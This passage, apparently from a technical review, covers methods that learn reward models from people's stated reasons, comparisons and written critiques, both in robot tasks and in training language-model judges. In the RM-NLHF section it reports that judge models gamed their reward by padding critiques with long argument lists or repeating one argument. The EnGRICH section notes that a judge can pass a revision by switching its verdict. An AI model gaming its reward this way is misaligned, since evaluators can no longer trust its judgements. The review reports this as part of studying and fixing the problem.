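In another image test, the misleading feature was the background colour, and the stated reasons varied from pair to pair. This time ReCouPLe-IC, the lenient version, did better, with 79.3% and 90.0% on two pushing tasks against 71.3% and 76.0% for ReCouPLe-EC. Learning from comparisons alone gave 36.7% and 22.7%. This fits the researchers' view that the lenient version is better when preferences have many causes.

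### A new task, new wording and fewer reasons

The same reason can apply to many tasks, so what a robot learns from it might carry over to a task for which it has no comparisons. Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on three tasks in Meta-World, another simulator: pushing a puck to a goal, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and carrying it past a wall. They then tested the models on picking up the puck and placing it with no wall in the way, giving them no new input except a description of the task. They hoped the models could combine what they had learned by subtracting the part that deals with the wall from the task of carrying the puck past it.

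| Reward model | Accuracy on the new task | Accuracy on pushing past a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 54.7% | 89.3% |
| Adapted feature loss | 55.3% | 90.0% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 66.3% | 84.3% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 62.7% | 82.3% |

The models without ReCouPLe were only slightly better than chance on the new task. ReCouPLe-EC did clearly better, at 66.3%, but still got a third of the pairs wrong. The test set had 100 pairs per task, which gives each model's accuracy a standard error of about 5 points if the pairs were the same in every run. Robots that learned the new task from ReCouPLe's rewards also did better than those trained on the other two models' rewards.

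Improving transfer may have made ReCouPLe less accurate on one of the training tasks, pushing past a wall, where both versions scored 5 to 8 points below the other models. That difference is more than half the size of the gain on the new task, though Hwang and colleagues consider the differences on the training tasks unimportant. They expected the lenient version to do better in Meta-World, where each pair had its own reason, but it was less accurate than the other version on the new task.

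To test whether the method depended on particular wording, the researchers returned to the cube tasks and replaced "the cube is larger" with 16 paraphrases per task. Some used synonyms, some mentioned the cube's colour and some were negative, such as "smaller cube is not picked". ReCouPLe-EC's accuracy after the colour reversal rose from 82.0% to 86.7% on picking and from 94.0% to 96.7% on placing. ReCouPLe-IC's accuracy changed by less than 2 points. This is good evidence that T5 can handle different wordings of one idea, but real people would also give vague reasons, mistaken reasons and several reasons at once.

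Reasons take time to write, so Hwang and colleagues tried giving them for only a quarter of the pairs and used ordinary Bradley-Terry training for the rest. ReCouPLe-EC still scored 78.3% on picking and 94.0% on placing. Giving reasons for half the pairs was no better on picking, at 76.7%. Using fewer reasons could reduce annotation costs, but every reason in this test had the same content, so a quarter of them contained everything that the full set did. If people had 20 different reasons, a small sample could miss some of them.

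Reasons also made additional comparisons more useful. With 200 comparisons per task, ReCouPLe-EC scored 73.3% on picking, while the comparisons-only model scored 69.3% with 2,000. With 2,000 comparisons, ReCouPLe-EC scored 91.3%.

All the experiments ran in simulation, and a program supplied the reason for each choice. In the cube tasks, the reason was always the true and complete explanation. In Meta-World, the program drew a sentence from a list and was more likely to pick one about a component of the true reward that had contributed more, much as in Basu and colleagues' model of how people answer. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly and that the method still needs testing outside simulation.

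### Finding the moment a person means

*PREDILECT* uses a person's stated reason for preferring a trajectory to work out which part of it they liked. In the main example, a robot crosses a corridor to reach a star while people walk around it. A person picks one of two video clips and may explain why. The choice applies to each clip as a whole, so without an explanation, the reward model has no direct evidence of whether the person liked the robot's careful start or its quick finish.

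GPT-4 receives the person's explanation and a list of three features: distance to the goal, distance to the nearest human, and speed. For each feature the person mentioned, it labels whether they approved and whether the value was high or low. For example, it labels "Did not hit a human" as approval of a high distance to the nearest human. A program then measures that distance throughout the preferred clip and highlights the short stretch where it was highest.

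The highlights change the training loss:

total loss = comparison loss − a × reward in praised moments + b × reward in criticised moments

Here a and b are positive weights. Minimising this loss raises the reward of the praised moments and lowers that of the criticised ones, as the researchers say they want. Their printed formula has the opposite signs, probably by mistake. The designers choose the three features, but people don't see the list. The reward model takes the robot's full states and actions as input.

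In a simulated running task, the method earned a cumulative reward of 2,378 with 200 queries. Training on the highlights alone earned 635 with 200 queries and 968 with 400, so the highlights were useful alongside the comparisons but a poor replacement for them. The simulated teacher chose highlights by forward speed, which is most of what a running robot needs to learn, so they were probably unusually helpful in this task.

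The researchers then recruited people on Mechanical Turk and kept the data of 40, half of whom gave reasons. Each group labelled 400 pairs of clips. The robot trained with reasons settled at a reward just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained on comparisons alone. But the groups contained different people, and those who gave reasons had their chosen clip in front of them while they explained it. This extra attention may have improved their choices, apart from any benefit of the text itself. Training a second model on that group's comparisons, without the text, would have separated these effects.

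People who had a preference explained it 61% of the time, although this was optional. The researchers compared GPT-4's readings of the explanations with those of a human labeller. GPT-4 correctly identified features 86% of the time, approval or disapproval 77%, and high or low values 80%. Missing a feature does little harm, because the system still has the comparison. Adding a feature the person never mentioned is more serious, and 11.5% of the features GPT-4 reported were of this kind. Some of these may have come from the description of the robot's goal in its prompt. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes.

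The designers can also choose which reasons to use. When they used only the features related to safety, the robot kept its distance from people throughout training, whereas the robot trained on comparisons became less cautious.

### "Farther from the stove"

A person can also suggest how to improve a single trajectory instead of comparing two. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), the user watches a trajectory and types a remark such as "move farther from the stove". The system represents the remark as a step from that trajectory towards a better one.

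It first has to learn what the words mean. The training data for this stage consist of two trajectories, A and B, and a sentence describing how B differs from A. The sentence need not describe an improvement. If B is faster, "move faster" is correct even for someone who prefers slow robots. A network learns trajectory vectors φ and sentence vectors ψ by minimising

−log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The loss is small when the sentence vector points from A to B. On new data from two simulators, it pointed the right way 84.9% and 82.9% of the time.

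The system can then add a remark to any trajectory. Suppose the two entries of a vector stand for distance from the stove and speed, and the user watches a trajectory at (0.2, 0.5). If "farther from the stove" is (1, 0), the improved trajectory is at (1.2, 0.5). It exists only as a point in the network's space, since the robot has not performed it. The reward model learns from two kinds of comparison:

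- The improved trajectory is better than the original, so (1.2, 0.5) beats (0.2, 0.5).
- The improvement the user asked for is better than others they could have asked for. If "move faster" is (0, 1), then (1.2, 0.5) beats (0.2, 1.5).

With a linear reward function, the first comparison implies that the weight on distance is positive, and the second implies that it is larger than the weight on speed. This is pragmatic inference of the kind Lin and colleagues used for flights, because the system learns from what the user chose not to say. In simulation, using both comparisons worked better than using either alone.

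The arithmetic causes some problems. Training keeps the length of every sentence vector close to 1, so "a bit faster" and "much faster" would produce steps of about the same size. It also limits trajectory vectors to a length of about 1, but the vector for an improved trajectory can have a length of up to about 2. The reward model may therefore learn from trajectories that no robot could perform, much as swap augmentation can produce flights with two airlines. Unless the system filters out paraphrases, it could also treat "keep away from the stove" as an alternative that the user rejected by saying "move farther from the stove".

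Unlike ReCouPLe, this method has been tried by people with a real robot. Ten users watched an arm take a spoon off a hook while avoiding a pan. Each gave 20 remarks and, separately, 20 comparisons. They scored the language version 23.9% higher than the comparison version on average across the survey questions, and consistently rated the trajectories it chose higher. The ratings fell between the fifth and tenth remarks, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the small sample or to users becoming less lenient.

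A remark took 11.3% less time than a comparison, even with typing, partly because users had to watch only one trajectory. Nine of the ten users were satisfied with the time language took, and only one with the time comparisons took. But eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for language, perhaps because choosing between two videos takes little thought.

The system has no fixed list of features when it learns a user's preferences, but its vocabulary depends on the first stage of training. For the spoon task, the researchers made training sentences by rewording descriptions of speed, distance from the pan and success at picking up the spoon. They acknowledge that the system is limited to feedback about objects in its training data. It would still turn "don't drip on the counter" into a vector, but probably a meaningless one. The researchers also chose at random which trajectories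 to show users. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to active learning, in which the system chooses what to ask about.

### Criteria that annotators name

Sometimes neither of two trajectories is better overall. For example, a robot plating toast may use a spatula but drop the toast in one trajectory, and deliver it safely but unhygienically with its bare gripper fingers in the other. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), annotators can name several criteria, such as speed or hygiene, and pick the better trajectory on each.

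One reward model handles all the criteria. It receives the video and a question such as "What is the score for speed?", and its training minimises

−log σ(score of preferred trajectory on the criterion − score of the other trajectory on the criterion)

added up over all the criteria that the annotator judged. Peng and colleagues' loss for single features has the same form, but each of their features has a fixed place in a list. Here the criterion is text, so "fast" and "speed" can share what the model learns about either. The model starts from Qwen 3.5 VL 4B, a pretrained network that takes both images and text.

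Torne and colleagues keep the scores separate rather than combining them into a single reward. They label every trajectory in the robot's training data with its score on each criterion, then train the robot to reproduce trajectories with given scores. A user gets good behaviour by asking for high scores, and can later ask for a different balance without retraining the robot. This avoids having to learn how much hygiene to trade for speed, but someone still has to pick the target scores.

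On four tasks with a real robot arm, the method succeeded 75% of the time on average, compared with 37% for copying demonstrations and successful attempts and 33% for learning from overall preferences. Each pair of videos produced about five labels for the new method, so the researchers also gave the overall-preference method about as many labels on most tasks, but its average rose only to 34%. One task was to put a cube in a requested bowl, which single overall preferences are badly suited to express. The advantage doesn't depend on that task, since without it the new method still averages 73% and neither alternative exceeds 40%. With 20 attempts per task, the success rate for a single task can easily be off by 10 points.

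The results in simulation were less uniform. On a task of rearranging objects, the success rate was 84%, compared with 79% for overall preferences with the same number of labels, a difference well within the margin of error. In another task, the robot places a nut on one of two pegs. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The trained robot placed the nut on the right peg faster than any demonstration had, apparently by combining what it had learned about speed and position.

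Most of the experiments gave people less freedom than the method's name suggests. Annotators wrote their own criteria only for the toast task, where they used 41 different labels across 295 pairs. The other three real tasks had predefined criteria, and the simulated tasks used a separate output for each criterion instead of language. The experiments show that judging several criteria separately works much better than asking for one overall judgement, but they provide less evidence that it matters who chooses the criteria.

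Annotators needed a little over half as much time per label as they did for overall preferences, because they could give several labels after watching one pair of videos. They did spend longer on each pair.

### Predicting the reason as a second output

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people tick reasons instead of writing them. Annotators compare two routes that a simulated off-road vehicle took around obstacles, and mark the one they prefer with tags such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". A small neural network learns to predict both the choice and the tags. The tags are not part of the reward formula, and affect the reward only because both predictions use the same hidden layer, which may represent clearance better if it is trained to predict that tag.

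This design has a fixed list of tags and a fixed list of measurements, such as progress and distance to obstacles. The network uses the 350 comparisons that people labelled to learn which measurements belong to which tag, so nobody has to specify the matches.

The vehicle's final reward adds the learned human reward to a task reward for reaching the goal without a collision. In the main comparison, adding the human reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. That doesn't show that the tags helped, because the baseline had no human reward. A second experiment separates the effects of the components. It also includes a smoothing penalty, unrelated to reasons, that discourages large rewards and sudden changes in reward.

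| Weight of human reward | What the human reward learned from | Success rate | Distance from obstacles | Chosen by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Comparisons | 66.7% | 1.82 | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | Comparisons and tags | 73.3% | 1.90 | 65.4% |
| 0.1 | Comparisons, with smoothing | 75.0% | 1.80 | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | Comparisons and tags, with smoothing | 78.3% | 1.99 | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Comparisons | 65.0% | 1.78 | 23.1% |
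| 0.2 | Comparisons and tags | 68.3% | 2.01 | 66.6% |
| 0.2 | Comparisons, with smoothing | 81.7% | 2.05 | 81.8% |
| 0.2 | Comparisons and tags, with smoothing | 73.3% | 2.18 | 80.0% |

The last column comes from a study in which three annotators judged routes without knowing which system produced them. A human reward learned from plain comparisons gave about the same success rate as no human reward. Adding tags raised the success rate by 3 to 7 points and made annotators much more likely to choose the vehicle's routes. But smoothing did at least as well on both measures without using reasons. Adding tags on top of smoothing raised the success rate by 3 points at the lower weight and reduced it by 8 at the higher one, and annotators did not like the routes any better.

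The tags, one of which was "safe clearance", seem to have helped the vehicle keep its distance from obstacles. Although the differences were small relative to the variation between runs, the distance was greater with the tags than without them in all four cases. Nayak and colleagues describe comparisons with smoothing as a strong alternative to their full method.

### What silence means

When a person says they preferred a trajectory "because the cube is larger", these systems infer very different things about the cube's colour and everything else the person didn't mention.

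| Method | Assumption about properties the person did not mention |
|---|---|
| ReCouPLe-EC | Together, they made no difference to the choice |
| ReCouPLe-IC | Together, they made less difference than the stated reason |
| *PREDILECT* | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Changing one of them would help less than the change the person asked for |
| Torne and colleagues | None, since a criterion without a judgement adds nothing to the loss |
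| Nayak and colleagues | The person would leave those tags unticked for a similar trajectory |

ReCouPLe-EC makes the strongest assumption, but its loss applies only to the sum of the unmentioned contributions, so two large ones can cancel out. A traveller who picked a flight for its price could also care strongly about airlines and stops, as long as the airline counted in the flight's favour as much as the stops counted against it. Both versions of ReCouPLe can still go wrong in the same way as swap augmentation. For the traveller who said she took "the cheap one" when stops had mattered more, ReCouPLe-EC would push the contribution of stops towards zero, and ReCouPLe-IC would push it below that of price.

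Yang and colleagues' assumption is easier to satisfy. It holds even if a user who asks a robot to stay farther from the stove also cares a great deal about speed, as long as distance is the more urgent problem in the trajectory they just watched. It fails when people mention whatever is easiest to put into words, such as typing "faster" because it is easier than describing how the gripper should approach a handle.

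Nayak and colleagues' network learns from unticked boxes as well as ticked ones. If a route was smooth but the annotator ticked only "safe clearance", the network learns to predict no tick for smoothness. This is correct as a prediction of what annotators will tick, but learning it could make the shared layer worse at representing smoothness, and so make the reward less sensitive to it.

*PREDILECT* and the method of Torne and colleagues avoid these errors by inferring nothing from what a person doesn't mention, but this means they don't use the information that ReCouPLe uses to rule out colour. If *PREDILECT* highlights the moment when a robot lifts a large red cube, it raises the reward for everything in that moment, including the redness. Similarly, a model that learns to score "size" from large red and small blue cubes can get every label right by scoring colour instead. Neither paper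 includes a test in which a misleading feature is reversed, and Hwang and colleagues did not compare ReCouPLe with either method, so it is not known how much accuracy the two methods lose by ignoring what people leave out.

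## Human critiques in the training of language models

People who compare two written answers mention things like tact or a missed point. These are harder to measure than a robot's speed or its distance from the nearest person, and changing one of them usually means rewriting the answer. Researchers who train language models therefore tend to work with the text of people's reasons instead of altering the answers. They train models to write their own reasons, and some use people's reasons to check the quality of the models' reasons.

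### Learning to explain a choice

Many language models learn from comparisons through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. DPO treats the reward of a response as

reward = β × log(probability of the response now / probability of the response before training)

where β is a positive constant. Training puts the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model until it gives the recorded choices a high probability.

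Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add a term for the reason:

total loss = DPO loss − γ × log P(reason | question, responses and choice)

The number γ sets how much the reason counts. To lower the added term, the language model has to get better at explaining why one response beat the other. The researchers derive the loss by splitting a probability into two factors:

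P(choice and reason) = P(choice) × P(reason | choice)

Basu and colleagues' model of people who name a feature splits into two factors in the same way, but one set of feature weights determines both, so naming a feature directly changes the estimated reward. In Just and colleagues' loss, no equation connects the reason to the reward. The reason can change the trained model's answers only because one network learns both tasks, as with the tags in Nayak and colleagues' driving experiment.

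Including reasons with preferences still seems to help. Just and colleagues report that their method needed up to three times less data than ordinary DPO. With the same amount of data, it raised the win rate against a model trained only on example answers by 8–9%. The resulting model was also less prone to long-winded and untruthful answers. When the reasons mentioned conciseness, its responses became much shorter, which suggests that the model learned from what the reasons said.

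An off-the-shelf language model, not a person, wrote these reasons, and models with 8 billion parameters or fewer were good enough. The reasons are plausible explanations for the recorded choices, but they aren't evidence of what the annotators had in mind. If an annotator preferred an answer for its tact and the generated reason is its accuracy, training reinforces the wrong explanation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from what the model that wrote the reasons had already learned about good answers.

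The researchers also argue from information theory that good reasons reduce the number of comparisons needed, but this argument is weaker evidence for the method than the experiments are. It concerns a model that reads the reason before predicting the preference, whereas their loss trains a model to write the reason after learning the preference. The argument also assumes that the preference almost determines the reason. Since a preference carries at most one bit, such a reason could carry little more than one bit, and a paragraph of explanation carries much more than that.

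### Right by luck

A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique of two responses and then picks the better one. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several critiques and verdicts for each pair, and training makes the ones with correct verdicts more likely.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, point out that a judge choosing between two responses can be right by luck. In one of their examples, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution, and a person prefers response A because B contains historical errors. The judge also picks A, so it earns the full reward if the reward is based only on the verdict, but its critique states that both responses are factually correct and that A is better structured.

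To find out how common this is, the researchers used HelpSteer3, a public dataset of comparisons covering general chat, science, code and several languages. Its annotators wrote reasons for their preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared these critiques with those of several judges, and a judge's critique counted as flawed if it shared too few of the human's main arguments.

Guessing alone would produce many flawed critiques. Suppose a judge either knows the answer or tosses a coin, and is right a fraction *a* of the time. Its wrong verdicts, a fraction 1 − *a* of the total, are all unlucky guesses. Lucky guesses are equally common, so they make up (1 − *a*) / *a* of its correct verdicts. The last column of the table gives this share for comparison.

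| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with flawed critiques | Lucky share if the judge knows or guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | 24% |
| RM-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 65.0% | 44.2% | 54% |

The measured rates are consistent with a mixture of knowledge and guessing. In mathematics, by contrast, the same researchers found that models almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, because right answers are hard to guess.

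The two measurements are not quite comparable, though. A mathematical solution only had to be valid, whereas a critique had to make much the same points as the human one. Two people can prefer the same essay for different good reasons, and one of their critiques would still be counted as flawed. The rates in the table therefore include both bad critiques and reasonable disagreement, and it isn't clear how much of each.

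### Credit for making the same points

Wang and colleagues give a judge extra reward when its critique agrees with the human one. During training, GPT-5 mini reads both critiques and counts their key arguments, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own. Here precision is the share of the judge's key arguments that match a human one, and recall is the share of the human's that the judge found. The two combine into a single score:

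F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A critique earns credit if F1 is above 0.5. For example, suppose a person compares two travel plans and rejects plan B for being over budget and too rushed.

| Judge's key arguments against plan B | Precision | Recall | F1 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over budget | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Over budget, poor hotel | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | No |
| Over budget, too rushed, poor hotel | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 | Yes |

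The judge in the second row loses its credit because it mentioned the hotel, even if the hotel is poor. The method treats an argument the person didn't make as a mistake, much as swap augmentation treats a feature the person didn't mention as irrelevant. If the person identified a fatal error, such as a harmful statement, the method ignores the person's other arguments.

The full reward is

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
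- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique earns no credit
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the critique earns credit

where λ is between 0 and 1. A judge gets nothing for a good critique with a wrong verdict, partly because the researchers found that such critiques are rare. The training algorithm compares each output with the average of eight written for the same pair. If all eight verdicts are right, a reward for the verdict alone teaches the judge nothing, but credit for critiques still separates the better outputs from the worse ones.

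The approach depends on whether overlap with a human critique is a good measure of quality. Wang and colleagues checked this on only 49 examples, which they labelled by hand as sound or flawed. They compared this measure with asking a language model whether the critique was correct.

| Model doing the checking | Asked directly | F1 with all human arguments | F1 with key human arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
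| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 85.7% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

The researchers chose GPT-5 mini with key arguments because it was cheaper than Gemini. It was right on 42 of 49 examples (85.7%), so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. GPT-4o mini scored 26.5%, which is odd because guessing would give about 50%. If GPT-4o mini approved every critique, then only 13 of the 49 were sound, and a checker that rejected every critique without reading it would have been right on 36 (73.5%), only six fewer than GPT-5 mini.

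Judges also learned to exploit the measure. When the researchers rewarded recall instead of F1, the judge produced long lists of arguments so that some would match. With F1, it eventually started repeating the same argument. The researchers fixed this by telling the scoring model to give zero to any critique that repeats itself.

### Predicting the credit where no critique exists

Most comparison datasets contain only labels. Wang and colleagues trained their judges on 164,062 pairs, and only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 had human critiques. For the rest, they trained an auxiliary model, MetaRM, to predict the reward a critique would have received if there had been a human critique to compare it with.

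MetaRM reads the question, both responses and the judge's critique, and outputs a number. On HelpSteer3, where the true reward is known, training minimises

(predicted reward − actual reward)²

On other data, a correct verdict earns 1 plus any amount by which MetaRM's prediction exceeds 1. A wrong verdict earns zero, whatever MetaRM predicts.

The judge's critiques change as it learns, so a MetaRM trained only on early critiques becomes less accurate. The researchers therefore update MetaRM at every step, using the judge's latest critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs, before MetaRM scores the other data.

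They tested this by splitting HelpSteer3 in two and hiding the human critiques in one half. Rewarding critiques in one half and only verdicts in the other did worse than ignoring the critiques, which the researchers attribute to conflicting reward signals. Using a fixed MetaRM for the half without critiques raised average benchmark accuracy from 53.5% to 54.9% for a judge based on Qwen, and from 61.7% to 62.7% for one based on Llama. Updating MetaRM gave 55.5% and 63.6%, about as good as using human critiques for both halves, though both halves came from the same dataset.

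MetaRM's predictions were less reliable on their own. When the researchers removed the verdict check and used only MetaRM's number for the second half, the Qwen judge improved slightly to 55.8%, but the Llama judge fell to 61.4%.

### What the critiques added

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues compared their method, RM-NLHF, with two other families of judges, RM-R1 and RRM, built from the same starting models. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

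| Judge | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 66.7% |
| RM-R1 | 57.6% | 70.4% |
| RRM | 58.9% | 70.1% |
| RM-NLHF without credit for critiques | 61.6% | not reported |
| RM-NLHF | 63.4% | 73.0% |

The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the smaller RM-NLHF judge, but that figure leaves out one of the seven benchmarks, while the other judges' averages include all seven. The fairest comparison is with the same training without credit for critiques. With all seven benchmarks included, the critiques added 1.9 points, not the 3.2 that the printed averages imply. The improvement was small but appeared on every benchmark. Most of the lead over RM-R1 and RRM must have come from other differences, such as the training data.

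The correction also weakens two of the paper's smaller claims. Giving credit to good critiques with wrong verdicts lowered the average by only 0.6 points, and training MetaRM on data without human critiques made almost no difference.

The critiques changed more than the accuracy did. Compared with a judge trained only on verdicts, the judge used more distinct adjectives and verbs on HelpSteer3 (4,436 versus 1,633), and it wrote "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. A larger vocabulary doesn't prove that the critiques were better, but one experiment tested their usefulness. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote a small model's responses, making only the changes a critique called for. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, the rewritten programs passed 87.2% of the time with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with those of the verdict-only judge. The gains were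 1.4 points on mathematics and 0.5 points on general chat.

Each judge also picked the best of eight programs for every HumanEval+ problem. RM-NLHF's picks passed 86.0% of the time. The verdict-only judge's picks passed 75.0% of the time, below the 77.1% for the small model's answers without any selection. The researchers then trained a chat model with each judge. Four language models compared the results and on average preferred the RM-NLHF version in 52.3% of cases and the verdict-only version in 39.4%. The RM-NLHF version's answers were shorter, so length doesn't explain the preference.

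Training took 26% longer per step for the smaller judge and 17% longer for the larger one. People also have to write the critiques, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the critiques in HelpSteer3 may not suit populations with different preferences. A judge rewarded for matching the annotators' arguments learns what they considered important as well as how to support a verdict.

### Checking one point at a time

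RM-NLHF reduces each critique to a single yes or no. A no shows that the judge's critique was too different from the human one, but not which argument it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to keep more of that detail in *EnGRICH*.

The method uses two helper models during training. The first reads the question and both responses, and lists up to five specific points that a good critique should make. The second compares the judge's critique with the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. Qwen3.7-Max, a larger model, turned human critiques from HelpSteer3 into example lists for the first helper and wrote example marks for the second.

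If *m* points match, *u* are missing and *e* are incorrect, the critique's score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the list has four points, and the judge gets two right, leaves one out and gets one wrong. Its score is 4/7, or 0.57. Adding the missing point would raise the score to 0.75, and correcting the wrong one would raise it to 0.86. Deleting the wrong one would raise it to 0.67, so the judge scores higher by omitting a point than by getting it wrong.

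The score ignores anything the judge writes that isn't on the list, so the judge that mentioned the poor hotel would lose no points. This is fairer to good arguments that the annotator didn't think of, but it also doesn't penalize irrelevant or false arguments about points that aren't on the list. Li and colleagues report that their judge's critiques were about as long as those of other judges, so it doesn't seem to have exploited this by adding a lot of text.

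A correct verdict earns 1 plus half the critique's score. A wrong verdict earns nothing, so when all eight verdicts on a pair are wrong, the rewards are equal and the judge can't learn from them. In that case, the system picks one critique at random and shows the judge the list of points and how that critique did on each. The judge then writes a new critique and verdict without being told which response is better. If the new verdict is right, it replaces the old one, and training teaches the judge to produce it without seeing the list.

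This method uses the content of the critique to suggest an improvement, which a single number can't do. But the system accepts a revision based on its verdict alone, so a revision can still be accepted by luck. With only two options, a judge that was wrong can always succeed by switching its answer. Li and colleagues hide the right answer to discourage this, and acknowledge that a successful revision doesn't guarantee a better critique.

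The first helper keeps learning during training. It gets more reward when its lists give higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts than to those with wrong ones. On HelpSteer3, it also has to rank equally correct critiques in the same order as the list based on the human critique. Of the 60,000 training pairs, 48,000 have no human critique, so preference labels are the only new information for most of the data.

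### A comparison with the earlier method

Li and colleagues trained judges from two starting models and tested them on seven benchmarks, six of which Wang and colleagues had also used. The table gives the averages.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reward for correct verdicts | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2% | 67.2% |
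| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH scored highest in the table on every benchmark with both starting models. RM-NLHF did about as well as training on verdicts alone, so its 1.9-point advantage did not carry over. A competing group ran this comparison with other starting models and 60,000 pairs instead of 164,062, so it is not an exact replication. Even so, it suggests that rewarding overlap with human critiques doesn't reliably make a judge more accurate.

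Training Qwen3-4B to reproduce the human critiques and verdicts in HelpSteer3 made it less accurate. People's critiques seem to work better as a standard for checking a model's own reasoning than as text for it to copy.

The researchers removed parts of EnGRICH from the Gemma judge one at a time to see which mattered. They also measured how often the judge's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, using the same threshold as Wang and colleagues but with GPT-5.5 as the checker.

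| Version of EnGRICH | Average accuracy | Correct verdicts with flawed critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No reward for critiques | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| No guided revisions | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| First helper stops learning | 66.7% | 23.0% |
| Critiques used only on HelpSteer3 pairs | 67.4% | 22.1% |

Rewarding critiques reduced the number of flawed ones the most. But freezing the first helper after it had learned from human critiques lowered accuracy the most, and made the judge less accurate than one trained on verdicts alone. Using the lists only on HelpSteer3 pairs also removed the advantage. So the 12,000 human critiques did not improve accuracy much until the system used preference labels to adapt what it had learned from them to the other 48,000 pairs.

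To test whether the human critiques were needed, Li and colleagues varied the number of HelpSteer3 pairs with critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 labels. Accuracy and critique quality both improved as they added critiques, so the critiques seem to contribute something that the labels don't.

### Two measures of a good critique

EnGRICH's critiques look fairly sound by the 17.1% in the table, but less so by a stricter measure. For this measure, GPT-5.5 split each human critique and the judge's critique into separate claims, then matched the two lists one to one, with partial credit for partial matches. The researchers included only pairs on which every judge they compared gave the right verdict, so that a judge wouldn't score higher just for being right more often.

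On this measure, the full method scored 19.4%, compared with 15.0% without the reward for critiques. If a person and a judge each make five claims, 19.4% is about one full match. The earlier measure counts only key arguments and requires an F1 above 0.5, so a critique can pass if it includes the main reason but matches the human critique on little else. The judge seems to have become better at identifying decisive reasons, but its critiques are still quite different from human ones.

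Both measures use the human critique as the standard, so a judge would score badly if it gave a better reason than an annotator's poor one. Training also used human reasons as the standard, so any improvement could come partly from imitating the annotators' habits.

Li and colleagues therefore also tested the judges by training a 4-billion-parameter chat model with each one and measuring how often it followed instructions exactly. The model scored 84.8% before training, 83.7% after training with the verdict-only judge, 84.1% with RM-NLHF and 87.1% with EnGRICH. It also did best with EnGRICH on two tests of general chat. These differences are modest, but they don't depend on whether a critique resembles a human one.

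### Training on the words themselves

In both of these systems, the chat model trains only on scores derived from the judge's verdicts and never reads the critiques. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that reducing feedback to scores loses too much information. One reviewer might write that a response is redundant but correct, and another that a response is compact but full of typos. Both comments could become a score of 0.8, although they call for opposite changes. A remark like "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" has no obvious score. Scores are also hard to compare across tasks, because praise is easier to earn on a simple maths problem than on a difficult program.

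A feedback-conditional policy is a language model that takes a question and some feedback as input and writes a response that would receive that feedback. It is trained on questions, responses and comments on those responses. The model reads the comment followed by the question and learns to reproduce the response. Bad responses are useful too, because they teach the model what kinds of answers draw complaints. After training, a user can put the praise they want to give before a new question to request a response that deserves it.

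Ideally, the model learns

P(response | question, feedback) ∝ P(response | question) × P(feedback | question, response)

This is Bayes' rule, which Lin and colleagues used to infer a traveller's weights from a remark. Here the unknown is the response. The next table gives an invented example in which a user asks a model for a travel plan that would earn the comment "correct and concise".

| Type of plan | Original probability | Chance of earning the comment | New probability |
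|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | 10% | 80% | 62% |
| Correct but long-winded | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| Wrong | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The model now gives a correct and concise plan 62% of the time instead of 10%, although nobody scored the plans. A different comment, such as "thorough", would shift the probabilities differently without retraining. Users of Torne and colleagues' robots have a similar choice, but they make it by asking for high scores on named criteria.

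A second stage of training improves the model further. The model answers new questions while aiming for praise. A person or another language model then comments on the answers, and the model trains on those comments. Luo and colleagues report that in pilot experiments this approach matched or beat two strong methods that use scores, without filtering out bad responses or converting comments into numbers.

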